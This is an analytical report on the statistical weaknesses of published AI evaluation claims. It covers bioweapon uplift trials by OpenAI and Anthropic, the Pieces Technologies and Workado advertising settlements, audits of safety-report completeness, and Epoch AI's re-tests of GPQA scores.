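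OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant as the only test. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, readers can estimate the interval that the text omits. A gain that passes a one-sided 5% test with 25 people per group is at least 1.68 standard errors, so the standard error was at most 0.52 points. A gain that fails at the 0.1% level is less than 3.27 standard errors, so the standard error was at least 0.27 points. The upper end of the usual 95% interval was therefore between 1.4 and 1.9 points. Describing the gain as "at most" mild is a claim about its upper limit, and an average gain of almost 2 points out of 10 might not be mild.

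### Gary Marcus's criticism

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the correction was a mistake. He wrote that researchers need it when they try many tests without a clear hypothesis, but that this trial had an obvious hypothesis: access to a language model makes people more accurate. He called the footnote "extremely dubious" and recommended a larger follow-up with a single test registered in advance. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said the public criticism centered on the correction, and asked whether statistical significance was the right focus at all.

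Marcus's argument is strong but depends on which test OpenAI had planned. Total accuracy is a natural main outcome, and a single planned test of it would need no correction. But OpenAI measured five outcomes and did not say it had chosen one in advance. If it had picked total accuracy after seeing the results, the uncorrected test would have overstated the evidence. As a reasonable compromise, OpenAI could have named one main outcome for each group of participants and corrected for two tests.

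Marcus was also right that 25 people per group is too few and that a null result cannot prove there is no effect. But some of his own figures are weaker evidence than he suggested. He noted that on all five tasks more experts reached 8 out of 10 with the model than without it, and compared this to five heads in a row, a 1-in-32 chance. The same 50 experts did all five tasks, however, so the results are not independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between the differences on any two tasks, all five would favour the model about one time in six by luck alone.

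Marcus also pointed out that on one task four of the 25 experts with the model reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it, and he described this as a fourfold increase. If the model made no difference and five experts succeeded in total, there would be a 17% chance that at least four of them were in the group with the model. Marcus singled out this result from several tasks after seeing the data, which is what the correction is meant for.

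OpenAI disclosed that the sample allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected", and that in safety tests false negatives may do much more harm than false positives. It said it had limited the number of participants partly because every trial teaches more people about biological threats. The post's appendix names the statistical test, although Marcus complained that OpenAI had not named it. The appendix also covers cut-offs other than 8 out of 10, the one Marcus had called arbitrary, and reports similar results at 7.

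The weakness was in the summary, where OpenAI described the effect as mild at most. It disclosed only in the footnote and the list of limitations that the trial could easily have missed a larger effect. Bloomberg's report, which Marcus quoted, described "at most" a slight risk.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has since run several trials with fewer people. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% ± 13%. Participants with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reported these as uplifts of 2.53 and 1.70 times. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and an uplift of 5 times or more a significant additional risk.

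A ratio can be much less certain than it looks when the control group is small and its score is low. Anthropic did not define the plus-or-minus figures, which could mean several things, as with the mathematics tests. The ranges below are approximate and assume nine people per group.

| Meaning of the ± figure | 95% range, Opus 4 | 95% range, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between participants | 1.8 to 3.6 times | 1.2 to 2.5 times |
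| 95% interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 times | 0.9 to 3.0 times |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 times | 0.5 to 5.3 times |

For Opus 4, the ratio could be above 2.8 however the ± figures are interpreted. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to rule out the need for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and it applied them. This was more cautious than treating the small trial's ratio of 2.53 as a pass. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not need these safeguards. The trial supports that judgment only if the ± figures are standard deviations, but Anthropic also had evidence from other tests.

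The 5-times threshold may also have been impossible to reach. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that five times the control group's 25% is 125%. If the maximum score was 100%, even a perfect result would have been an uplift of only 4 times, below the level that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores.

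In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 by asking experts with doctorates to write a protocol for a difficult virology task. It had registered in advance that an uplift of more than 2-fold, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18, would be an important signal of increasing capability. The measured uplift was 1.97-fold, with an average of 5.8 critical failures. The group using the model scored 0.668 on average, which implies that the control group scored about 0.339. If the control group had scored about half a percentage point lower, the uplift would have reached 2-fold.

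Anthropic omitted the group sizes from the text, but its averages for older models show how small the groups could have been. The average of 8.36 critical failures with Opus 4 fits 92 failures among 11 people, and the average of 9.57 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 fits 67 among 7. These are the smallest groups that fit, if each protocol received a single whole-number count. In April 2026, Anthropic published the group sizes for the Opus 4.5 trial, with 10 people using the model and 11 in the control group. A trial with groups that small has 80% power only for effects of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

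### A threshold that moved

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, which made it harder for a model to trigger concern. Anthropic said that further analysis and consultation with experts had shown that the new threshold better represented real bottlenecks. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is on the safe side of both thresholds.

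Two months later, participants with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have triggered the old threshold but was far from the new one. The Anthropic card gives the group size as 12, so two or three more failures in total would have raised the average to 4.5 or above. Anthropic changed the threshold after seeing results for earlier models, but it published the change before it published the results for Mythos Preview. It had also warned in the Opus 4.5 card that the thresholds were very conservative and might change. These facts make it less likely that Anthropic moved the threshold so that Mythos Preview would pass, but readers still need the result under both thresholds.

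The Opus 4.6 card also gives different results for the earlier Opus 4.5 trial. Anthropic lists the Opus 4.5 group's average score as 0.61 instead of 0.668, and its critical failures as 5.6 instead of 5.8, without explaining the changes alongside the results. Regrading may have changed the control score too, so readers cannot recalculate the uplift, which was previously just under 2.

In another trial for Opus 4.6, 20 molecular biologists worked on creative research plans. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those without. Anthropic reported no significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, and cited this as part of its evidence that the model did not provide the creative leap needed for novel threats. A trial with two groups of ten would usually detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so the comparison could easily have missed a real improvement.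 The experts' judgement that no plan was both highly creative and likely to succeed is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on detecting a difference between groups.

Small trials can still provide good evidence when the effect is large. For example, participants using Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of only six people. That result is unlikely to be due to luck, although small trials that find significant effects tend to overestimate how large those effects are.

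### A laboratory trial with nine successes

All these trials tested written answers or plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether models helped people do practical laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing three core tasks.

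Only nine people succeeded, four of the 77 with AI models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues' trial had about 50% more participants than OpenAI's, but for a yes-or-no outcome, power also depends on how many people succeed. They had planned for 90% power, assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 250 people per group to have 80% power to detect an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

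A statistical model chosen after the trial combined all five tasks. It estimated that AI assistance raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of at least some benefit was about 86%. This analysis uses more of the data than the main outcome does, but it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be, and it depends on assumptions about how the tasks are related.

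The clearest sign of a benefit was on one task, which 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group completed. The difference was not quite significant among all participants (p = 0.059), but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). The second result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks compared. A safety researcher should still follow up on the difference, since dismissing a real benefit could be a worse mistake than investigating a false one.

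Hong and colleagues concluded that models from mid-2025 did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures but gave a modest benefit. Their main result alone can't support the finding of no substantial increase, because its interval includes a large increase. The combined estimate supports that finding better, though its upper limit is also 2.62. They acknowledged that the trial was underpowered and warned against using it as a worst-case estimate for later models or models with better tools.

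Clustering can also weaken human trials when each person does many tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based work, ten participants without scientific backgrounds completed written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. Another 47 participants, with scientific backgrounds, typically did one task each.

### Signs in a published trial

Four features of a published result are reasons to ask for more data:

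| Sign | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| "No significant effect" without an interval | The interval, and the smallest gain that would cause concern |
| Missing group sizes | The number of people assigned to each group and the number who finished |
| A threshold chosen or changed after results | A dated plan, and the result under each threshold |
| A ratio such as "2.5 times" on its own | Both groups' scores, their spread and the maximum possible score |

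A developer that wants to rule out a worrying effect can plan a large enough trial. If the model makes no difference, a trial needs about 50 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of half a standard deviation at the one-sided 5% level. Ruling out a gain of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 200 per group. Both numbers rise if the model helps a little. Large trials on dangerous tasks would expose many people to sensitive information, a concern OpenAI raised in 2024. Safer practice tasks would reduce that problem but make it less certain that the result applies to a real threat.

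Most companies have published no such trial for their current models. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one for Anthropic and none for the other six companies it examined. Ho and Berg found that, of eight developers, only Anthropic explicitly reported uplift trials of its current leading models. Anthropic's trials are easier to criticise partly because it published them. Ho and Berg thought that the need to keep dangerous information secret justified some omissions, but not leaving out details such as the range of possible scores. They noted that developers have an incentive to under-test or under-report dangerous abilities, and suggested trusting outside evaluators more.

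*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review published on LessWrong in 2026, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the expertise needed for novel chemical or biological weapons. But it warned that the human evaluations behind this conclusion may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of the conclusion, although it had given outside evaluators a similar version of the model to assess other risks.

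## Pieces Technologies and a claimed error rate below 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells hospitals an AI system that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is something the AI has made up. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company over this and similar claims. To support such a low rate, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations.

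### The claim and the settlement

At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. According to the Texas Attorney General (2024), investigators found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about how accurate and safe its products were. The announcement does not say whether the state measured an error rate itself, so it is unclear whether investigators found too many severe errors or only too little evidence that such errors were rare.

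Pieces denied that it had broken the law or misstated its error rate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. It also objected to the attorney general's press release. The agreement included no financial penalty.

For five years, Pieces must clearly disclose the meaning of any metric or benchmark it advertises and how it calculated the result. The HIPAA Journal reports that the company must also give customers documentation on the data and models behind its products, their intended uses, and their known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks. The documentation must cover misuses that make errors or harm more likely.

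The company's claimed error rate had changed before the settlement. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its system had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients. It gave the severe hallucination rate as "<.001" at the top of the announcement and as "less than 0.1%" in the text, which are the same rate. The later claim of less than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, is 100 times lower.

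The system may have improved that much. The chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said in 2023 that the error rate was improving rapidly and on track to fall below one in a million summaries. Alternatively, somebody may have added a percent sign to ".001". The number of summaries checked and severe errors found for each claim would show which explanation is right.

### Checking 300,000 summaries

The figure of 300,000 comes from the zero-result bound used earlier for attacks on Claude in Chrome. If reviewers find no errors in n independent outputs, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n with 95% confidence. If they find any errors, they need to check more outputs to support the same claim with the same confidence.

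| Severe errors found | Outputs to check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |
| 10 | 1.7 million |

The 2023 claim of less than 0.1% would have needed only about 3,000 checks with no severe errors.

Even a company whose claim is true may fail this test. If the real rate were 1 in 200,000, half the advertised limit, the chance of finding no severe errors in 300,000 outputs would be only 22%. If it were one in a million, the chance would be 74%. A company that wants to advertise a limit therefore needs either a product with an error rate far below that limit or a much larger sample.

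Pieces had plenty of summaries to check, 5.4 million according to Fierce Healthcare, but checking is slow. Clinical Trials Arena describes a study of medical summaries by two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama-3, in which a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label each summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or a year's work for about 230 people. Checking only for severe errors would be faster. Software could also pick out suspicious summaries for people to read, but Pieces would then need to know how many severe errors the software missed.

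The requirement is stricter if errors cluster by patient. The million summaries in the 2023 announcement averaged about 14 per patient, and a system that invents a diagnosis in one summary may repeat it in the patient's next one. At that average, 300,000 summaries would cover about 21,600 patients. If all of a patient's summaries shared the same errors, the 300,000 summaries would provide only 21,600 independent results, and finding no errors would support a rate below about 1 in 7,200.

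### Errors that reviewers miss

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers notice every severe error. If they catch only a share s of them, the upper bound after n checks with no errors found is approximately

3 / (n × s)

If reviewers miss 30% of severe errors, a clean result from 300,000 summaries supports only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 70,000. The company would need about 428,000 clean checks to support its original claim, or 600,000 if reviewers miss half. The number of errors found also needs adjusting, since if reviewers find three and miss 30%, there were probably about four.

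A company that relies on its customers to report problems could miss a far larger share of errors. In the 2023 announcement, a hospital executive cited the low percentage of edits that clinicians made to the summaries as reassurance. But a busy doctor may not check a summary against the full record, especially if an invented detail sounds plausible. If users reported only one in 100 severe errors, ten reports from a million summaries, a rate of 1 in 100,000, would mean 1,000 actual errors, or 1 in 1,000. These figures are only an illustration, because Pieces Technologies did not explain in the announcement how it had counted errors.

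A company can estimate its reviewers' miss rate by planting known errors in some of the summaries. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The planted errors need to be as hard to spot as real ones, or this estimate will be too high. Adding a second reviewer also helps. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors would together miss 9% if their mistakes were independent, but the actual figure will be higher because reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

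### Severe errors per what?

A rate has false precision if it has more digits than the data can support. If a company checks 10,000 summaries, a single error is 0.01%, so the company has no basis for reporting a rate of 0.001%. Checking more summaries can solve that problem, but readers still need to know what the company counted.

The word "severe" needs a definition. Fierce Healthcare lists two of the company's claims, a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and one below 1 per 100,000 for "severe" hallucinations. The two rates are the same, but it's unclear from the labels whether they describe the same kind of error.

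A reported error rate can depend heavily on how errors are defined. In a pilot at its hospital, Stanford University (2026) asked physicians to report inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions in AI-written discharge summaries as separate problems. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, feedback on 100 summaries found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. A hallucination rate excludes omissions, even though a missing allergy can be as dangerous as an invented one.

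With only two cases in 100, the 95% Wilson interval for Stanford's hallucination rate runs from 0.6% to 7%. If Pieces' system also hallucinated in 2% of summaries, its claim would be true only if no more than one in 2,000 of the summaries with hallucinations contained a severe one. Stanford's result comes from a different system and so doesn't show that Pieces' claim was false, but it does show that the claim could depend almost entirely on how the company distinguished severe hallucinations from ordinary ones.

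Others who repeat a figure also tend to leave out its definition. D Magazine wrote that 0.1% of summaries had "errors", a much broader category than the severe hallucinations that the 2023 rate measured.

The meaning of "<1 per 100,000" also depends on the unit, which could be patients, summaries or sentences. The table applies each reading to a million summaries, using the 72,000 patients from the 2023 announcement and assuming 20 sentences per summary.

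| Unit | Severe hallucinations allowed by the claim |
|---|---|
| Patient | fewer than 1 (counting affected patients) |
| Summary | 10 |
| Sentence | 200 |

Amarasingham's target of less than one error in a million summaries suggests that Pieces was counting errors per summary in 2023. The settlement now requires the company to state such definitions.

### Workado's 98%

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI. Workado sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98% accurate, or 98.3% in some places, and promoted it mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing.

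Workado had not built or tested the AI model behind the tool, according to the FTC's *Complaint*. Two Norwegian students had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and published it for anyone to use. They had trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. But Workado told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays, and that it worked on text from other AI models such as Claude and Bard.

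The 98.3% was a real result, but it came from tests on academic text. The students' own page, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* (Sivesind and Winje), lists 98.2% for this detector on research abstracts, from a sample of 3,000. That sample was large enough, since a score that high has a 95% margin of error of about half a percentage point, but the test used the same kind of writing as the training. A model can score well on such a test by learning how ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones, and those differences may not appear in a blog post.

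The students trained another detector on both Wikipedia articles and research abstracts, and its results varied with the type of text. Its F1 score, which combines missed AI text and false alarms into one number, was 99.7% on Wikipedia articles but 82.9% on abstracts.

When the FTC announced the proposed settlement in April 2025, it incorrectly called 53% the detector's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content. In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written non-academic text that the model correctly identified. Its accuracy, which also counts human-written text, was at best 74.5%. Comparing 98% with 53% therefore mixes two measures. The like-for-like comparisons are below, and the 99.7% comes from the students' page.

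| Measure | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.3% | 74.5% at best |
| AI-written text identified | 99.7% | 53.2% |

If both non-academic figures came from the same test and half the texts in it were AI-written, the model recognised about 96% of the human-written texts. That is close to the 97% implied by its results on abstracts, so nearly all of the decline came from AI-written text the model missed. The director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said the product "did no better than a coin toss". This is roughly right for AI-written text, but a coin toss would also mislabel half of all human writing as AI.

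Workado's claim is still unsupported after the correction, because 74.5% is almost 24 points below the advertised accuracy. The FTC alleged that Workado relied solely on the academic result, although the students had also publicly posted lower results for non-academic and mixed text. Choosing the most favourable of several published tests is a form of selective reporting, even if the company ran none of them.

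### The duty to keep evidence

The FTC charged that Workado's accuracy claim was false or misleading, or lacked support when the company made it. On this view, a company needs evidence for a figure before advertising it, so a test done after a complaint comes too late.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 requires Workado to support any future claim about how well its products detect AI content with competent and reliable evidence that is sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness. The company must keep its test protocols, data and statistical analyses, along with records of how it avoided overlap between training and test data. It must also document why the test data suit the product's expected uses, which addresses the weakness of the 98.3% figure.

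Workado must also keep any tests or complaints that contradict a claim until five years after it last makes that claim. This would help investigators detect selective reporting by comparing published results with unpublished ones. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation may bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088.

The public may never see these records. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The order itself contains no such duty, although one of its definitions still refers to a provision on public statements. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to also require independent testing, but it declined, saying the order already offered enough protection.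 Pieces, by contrast, must disclose how it calculates the metrics it advertises.

Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the claims were unlawful, and neither case is a binding precedent for other companies. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. But the agreements do bind the companies that signed them. Under the *Voluntary Compliance* section of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, breaking an agreement like the one Pieces signed is prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove one unless the company rebuts it. The state can also reopen the matter at any time. *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement*, a commentary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, concluded more broadly that authorities can act against AI companies under existing laws that are not specific to AI.

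Those general laws also apply to advertising by the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also prohibits these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This narrower rule could cover a misleading claim about a biological uplift trial, but normally not an inflated score on a mathematics test.

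The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to evaluating severe risks rigorously and reporting the results to the EU's AI Office. The code therefore covers some of the evidence behind safety figures, but it does not generally govern the scores developers advertise to customers.

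## What audits of many reports found, and whether missing details predict wrong numbers

The cases so far all involve figures that somebody had reason to question, so they can't show how often developers leave out details that readers need. Several research groups have checked larger sets of reports and results against a fixed list of details and found many details missing. It is less clear whether a number reported without those details is more likely to be wrong.

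### Three safety reports and a checklist

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, several of which cover details that were missing in earlier cases, such as the number of test items, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a developer could get a full score for clearly describing a bad test.

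In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had helped write the standard, applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them independently judged whether the developer had satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then discussed the disagreements and settled a few by majority vote. They also sent their ratings to the companies' safety teams, who could object. A developer that withheld a detail for security reasons could still get credit if an outside party confirmed that the detail was in order.

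On its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, but on another test in the same document it met only 8 of 22. On their best-documented tests, Anthropic met 11 of 23 and Google met 5 of 19.

The three companies often left out different things. All of them used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work. Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its result but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores but no labelled intervals. Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the chart, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. (On the virology test the experts had faced a harder format, so that comparison flatters the model.)

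In the researchers' overall count, 16 of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one company, so each company could improve its reports by copying the others. No company met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of the prompts and tools used to get the best out of the model, or a concrete statement of what results would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic, for instance, reported a score on 33 private questions about biological weapons. With so few questions, the standard error can be as high as 8.7 percentage points, and without an example, readers can't tell whether the questions required planning or only recall.

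The format of a test can also hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's format may have been too easy to separate them. OpenAI disclosed the format but not how it might affect the result, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not fully explain why the results differ.

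These ratings cover three reports from spring 2025 that were chosen because they were among the most detailed then available, so they probably overstate how good reporting was across the industry that year. Reporting may now be better than the ratings suggest. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and recommended that others score newer ones.

### Who ran the test, and with what access

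*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a wider but shallower audit, covered 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. It scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine kinds of context, such as the evaluators' expertise, the assumptions behind the test and any outside review. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored lowest on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15) and on what access and resources they had (0.35). Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

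In the table, the seven reports by outside evaluators have an average score of 0.97, and the 13 by developers average 0.80. The researchers did not make this comparison, and with so few reports, chance could easily produce the gap.

A granularity check also reveals an error in the audit itself. Two reports by government AI safety institutes each have an average of 1.25, which is impossible for nine whole-number scores. The average score for assumptions is 0.56, which is impossible for 20 whole-number scores. Both figures make sense if the two reports had no assumptions score when the researchers calculated the averages, because 10/8 is 1.25 and 10/18 is 0.56. The table gives each report a 1 for assumptions, so the averages should be 1.22 and 0.60. The overall average is still 0.86, so the error is harmless.

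### A database of 100,000 results

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked at individual scores instead of whole reports. They assembled about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The collection the project draws on has since grown to about 230,000 results, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

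The researchers grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Most benchmarks had only two such settings, temperature and maximum answer length. Temperature was missing from 93.9% of all combinations, and maximum answer length from 95.6%. Tests of agents needed a few more settings, two of which were always missing.

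This check does not cover the number of runs, so a score could pass it and still be the best of 27. A correct score could also fail it. For example, the maximum answer length may hardly matter on a multiple-choice test unless it cuts off the model's reasoning.

The database also has 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. On average, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers 0.0%. This is evidence that outsiders document their tests better, but the exact zero may partly reflect how the results were collected. The results came from testing software, public leaderboards and volunteers. Testing software records settings automatically, whereas a developer may mention them only in a footnote to a long PDF, and those details may never reach the database.

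The same problem affects the project's finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation, or 3 of the 28 fields on the researchers' list. Many of the fields come from automatically generated descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. The median benchmark therefore lacked one, however well its creators had documented it elsewhere.

In 94 of 181 groups (51.9%) where different organisations had tested the same model on the same benchmark, their scores differed by more than the researchers' threshold of 5%. But of all the model and benchmark pairs with reports from more than one party, only 7.2% exceeded the threshold, perhaps because many of those pairs had no scores on the same metric.

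Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is the same for every test and ignores sampling error. On a short test, chance alone can produce a difference above the threshold, as it did in more than half of the pairs of AIME runs from the small DeepSeek model. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, two single runs of a model that averages 85% have at most about a one-in-six chance of differing by more than 5 points. A reader would need the number of items and runs behind each score to judge how many of the 94 disagreements are real.

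The collection also contains a disproportionate number of English-language benchmarks and very large models. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, it has results from only one party. Models and benchmarks that several organisations chose to test are unlikely to be typical of the rest.

### Statistics in benchmark papers

The people who create benchmarks often omit error estimates too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced new tests of language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 17.1% chose any of their items at random, although the usual standard error formula assumes the items were drawn at random from a larger population.

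These percentages are approximate. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the papers, and when two of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The papers are academic publications, so the 16% does not apply directly to system cards. But developers take many of their tests from this literature, and when a benchmark is published without error bars, they have no example to follow.

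*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse, and it had declined over time for bias and environmental costs. Outsiders covered bias more thoroughly, but only developers can supply some other information, such as where the training data came from.

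Even a well-documented score can be hard to compare with the developer's previous one. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a 2026 essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, traces how Anthropic's method for that benchmark changed. For Claude 4, Anthropic went back to the full set of tasks, removed a planning tool and turned reasoning off. It averaged five runs for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, and five for Opus 4.7. OpenAI was more consistent, usually averaging four runs on its 477 tasks, but it did not give the number of runs for many of its other results.

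Only some of these changes are reasons not to compare the scores, though the essay treats them all that way. An average over 25 runs estimates the same quantity as an average over five, but more precisely. Turning reasoning on or removing a tool changes what the test measures. A change in the number of runs creates a bias only if the developer decides when to stop, or which runs to keep, after seeing the scores. The author describes how this could happen innocently. A company plans ten runs, technical faults spoil three, and with the launch approaching it reports an average of five. Readers would need to know how the company chose those five from the seven good runs.

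### Re-testing eight models on GPQA

Rerunning the tests is a more direct way to find out whether published scores are wrong. Epoch AI did this for GPQA Diamond, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. It found no significant difference between the published score and its own for any of the eight models, and concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

| Model | Published | Re-test | Difference | Standard error of re-test |
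|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that the company had endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than the re-test scores. The average difference across all seven was 1.1 points, or about two questions out of 198.

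Epoch AI tested each model separately, dividing the difference between the developer's score and its own by the standard error of its own score. A difference had to exceed 3.9 to 6.3 points, depending on the model, to count as significant, so a developer could have inflated its score by 3 points without being flagged.

The standard errors are also too large for this purpose, because they mostly reflect uncertainty about the choice of questions. For DeepSeek R1, the standard error of 3.2 points matches what the envelope formula gives for one run of 198 questions. The developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so most of that uncertainty cancels out when their scores are compared. The differences in the table also suggest that the standard errors are too large. If they were right, about a third of the eight differences should be larger than one standard error, and there would be only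 about a 5% chance of finding none, as the table does.

An alternative is to treat the seven differences as the data. Their standard deviation is 1.0 points, so their average has a standard error of about 0.4 points and a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.1 points. This is modest evidence that developers' scores run slightly high. This assumes that the differences are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with seven numbers. A cruder test using only the direction of each difference is less conclusive, because at least six of the seven would fall on the same side 12.5% of the time by chance. With Mistral included, the average falls to 0.7 points and the interval includes zero.

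A small consistent gap could arise without exaggeration, because developers know which prompts and settings suit their own models, and a standardised setup may lower each model's score slightly. It could also arise if developers published only their best runs. Publishing the best of three runs raises a score by 0.85 standard errors on average, so noise between runs of about 1.3 points would be enough to produce a gain of 1.1 points. The table can't distinguish between these explanations.

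The comparison makes large errors unlikely for these models on this test, but it provides much less assurance about other figures. GPQA Diamond is a well-known multiple-choice test that outsiders can easily run, so a developer who inflated a score on it would probably be caught. Nobody outside the company can repeat a private test of attacks on a browser extension or a survey of employees. Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA score was within the noise by Epoch AI's method, yet Meta had advertised a Chatbot Arena rating that belonged to a different version of the model.

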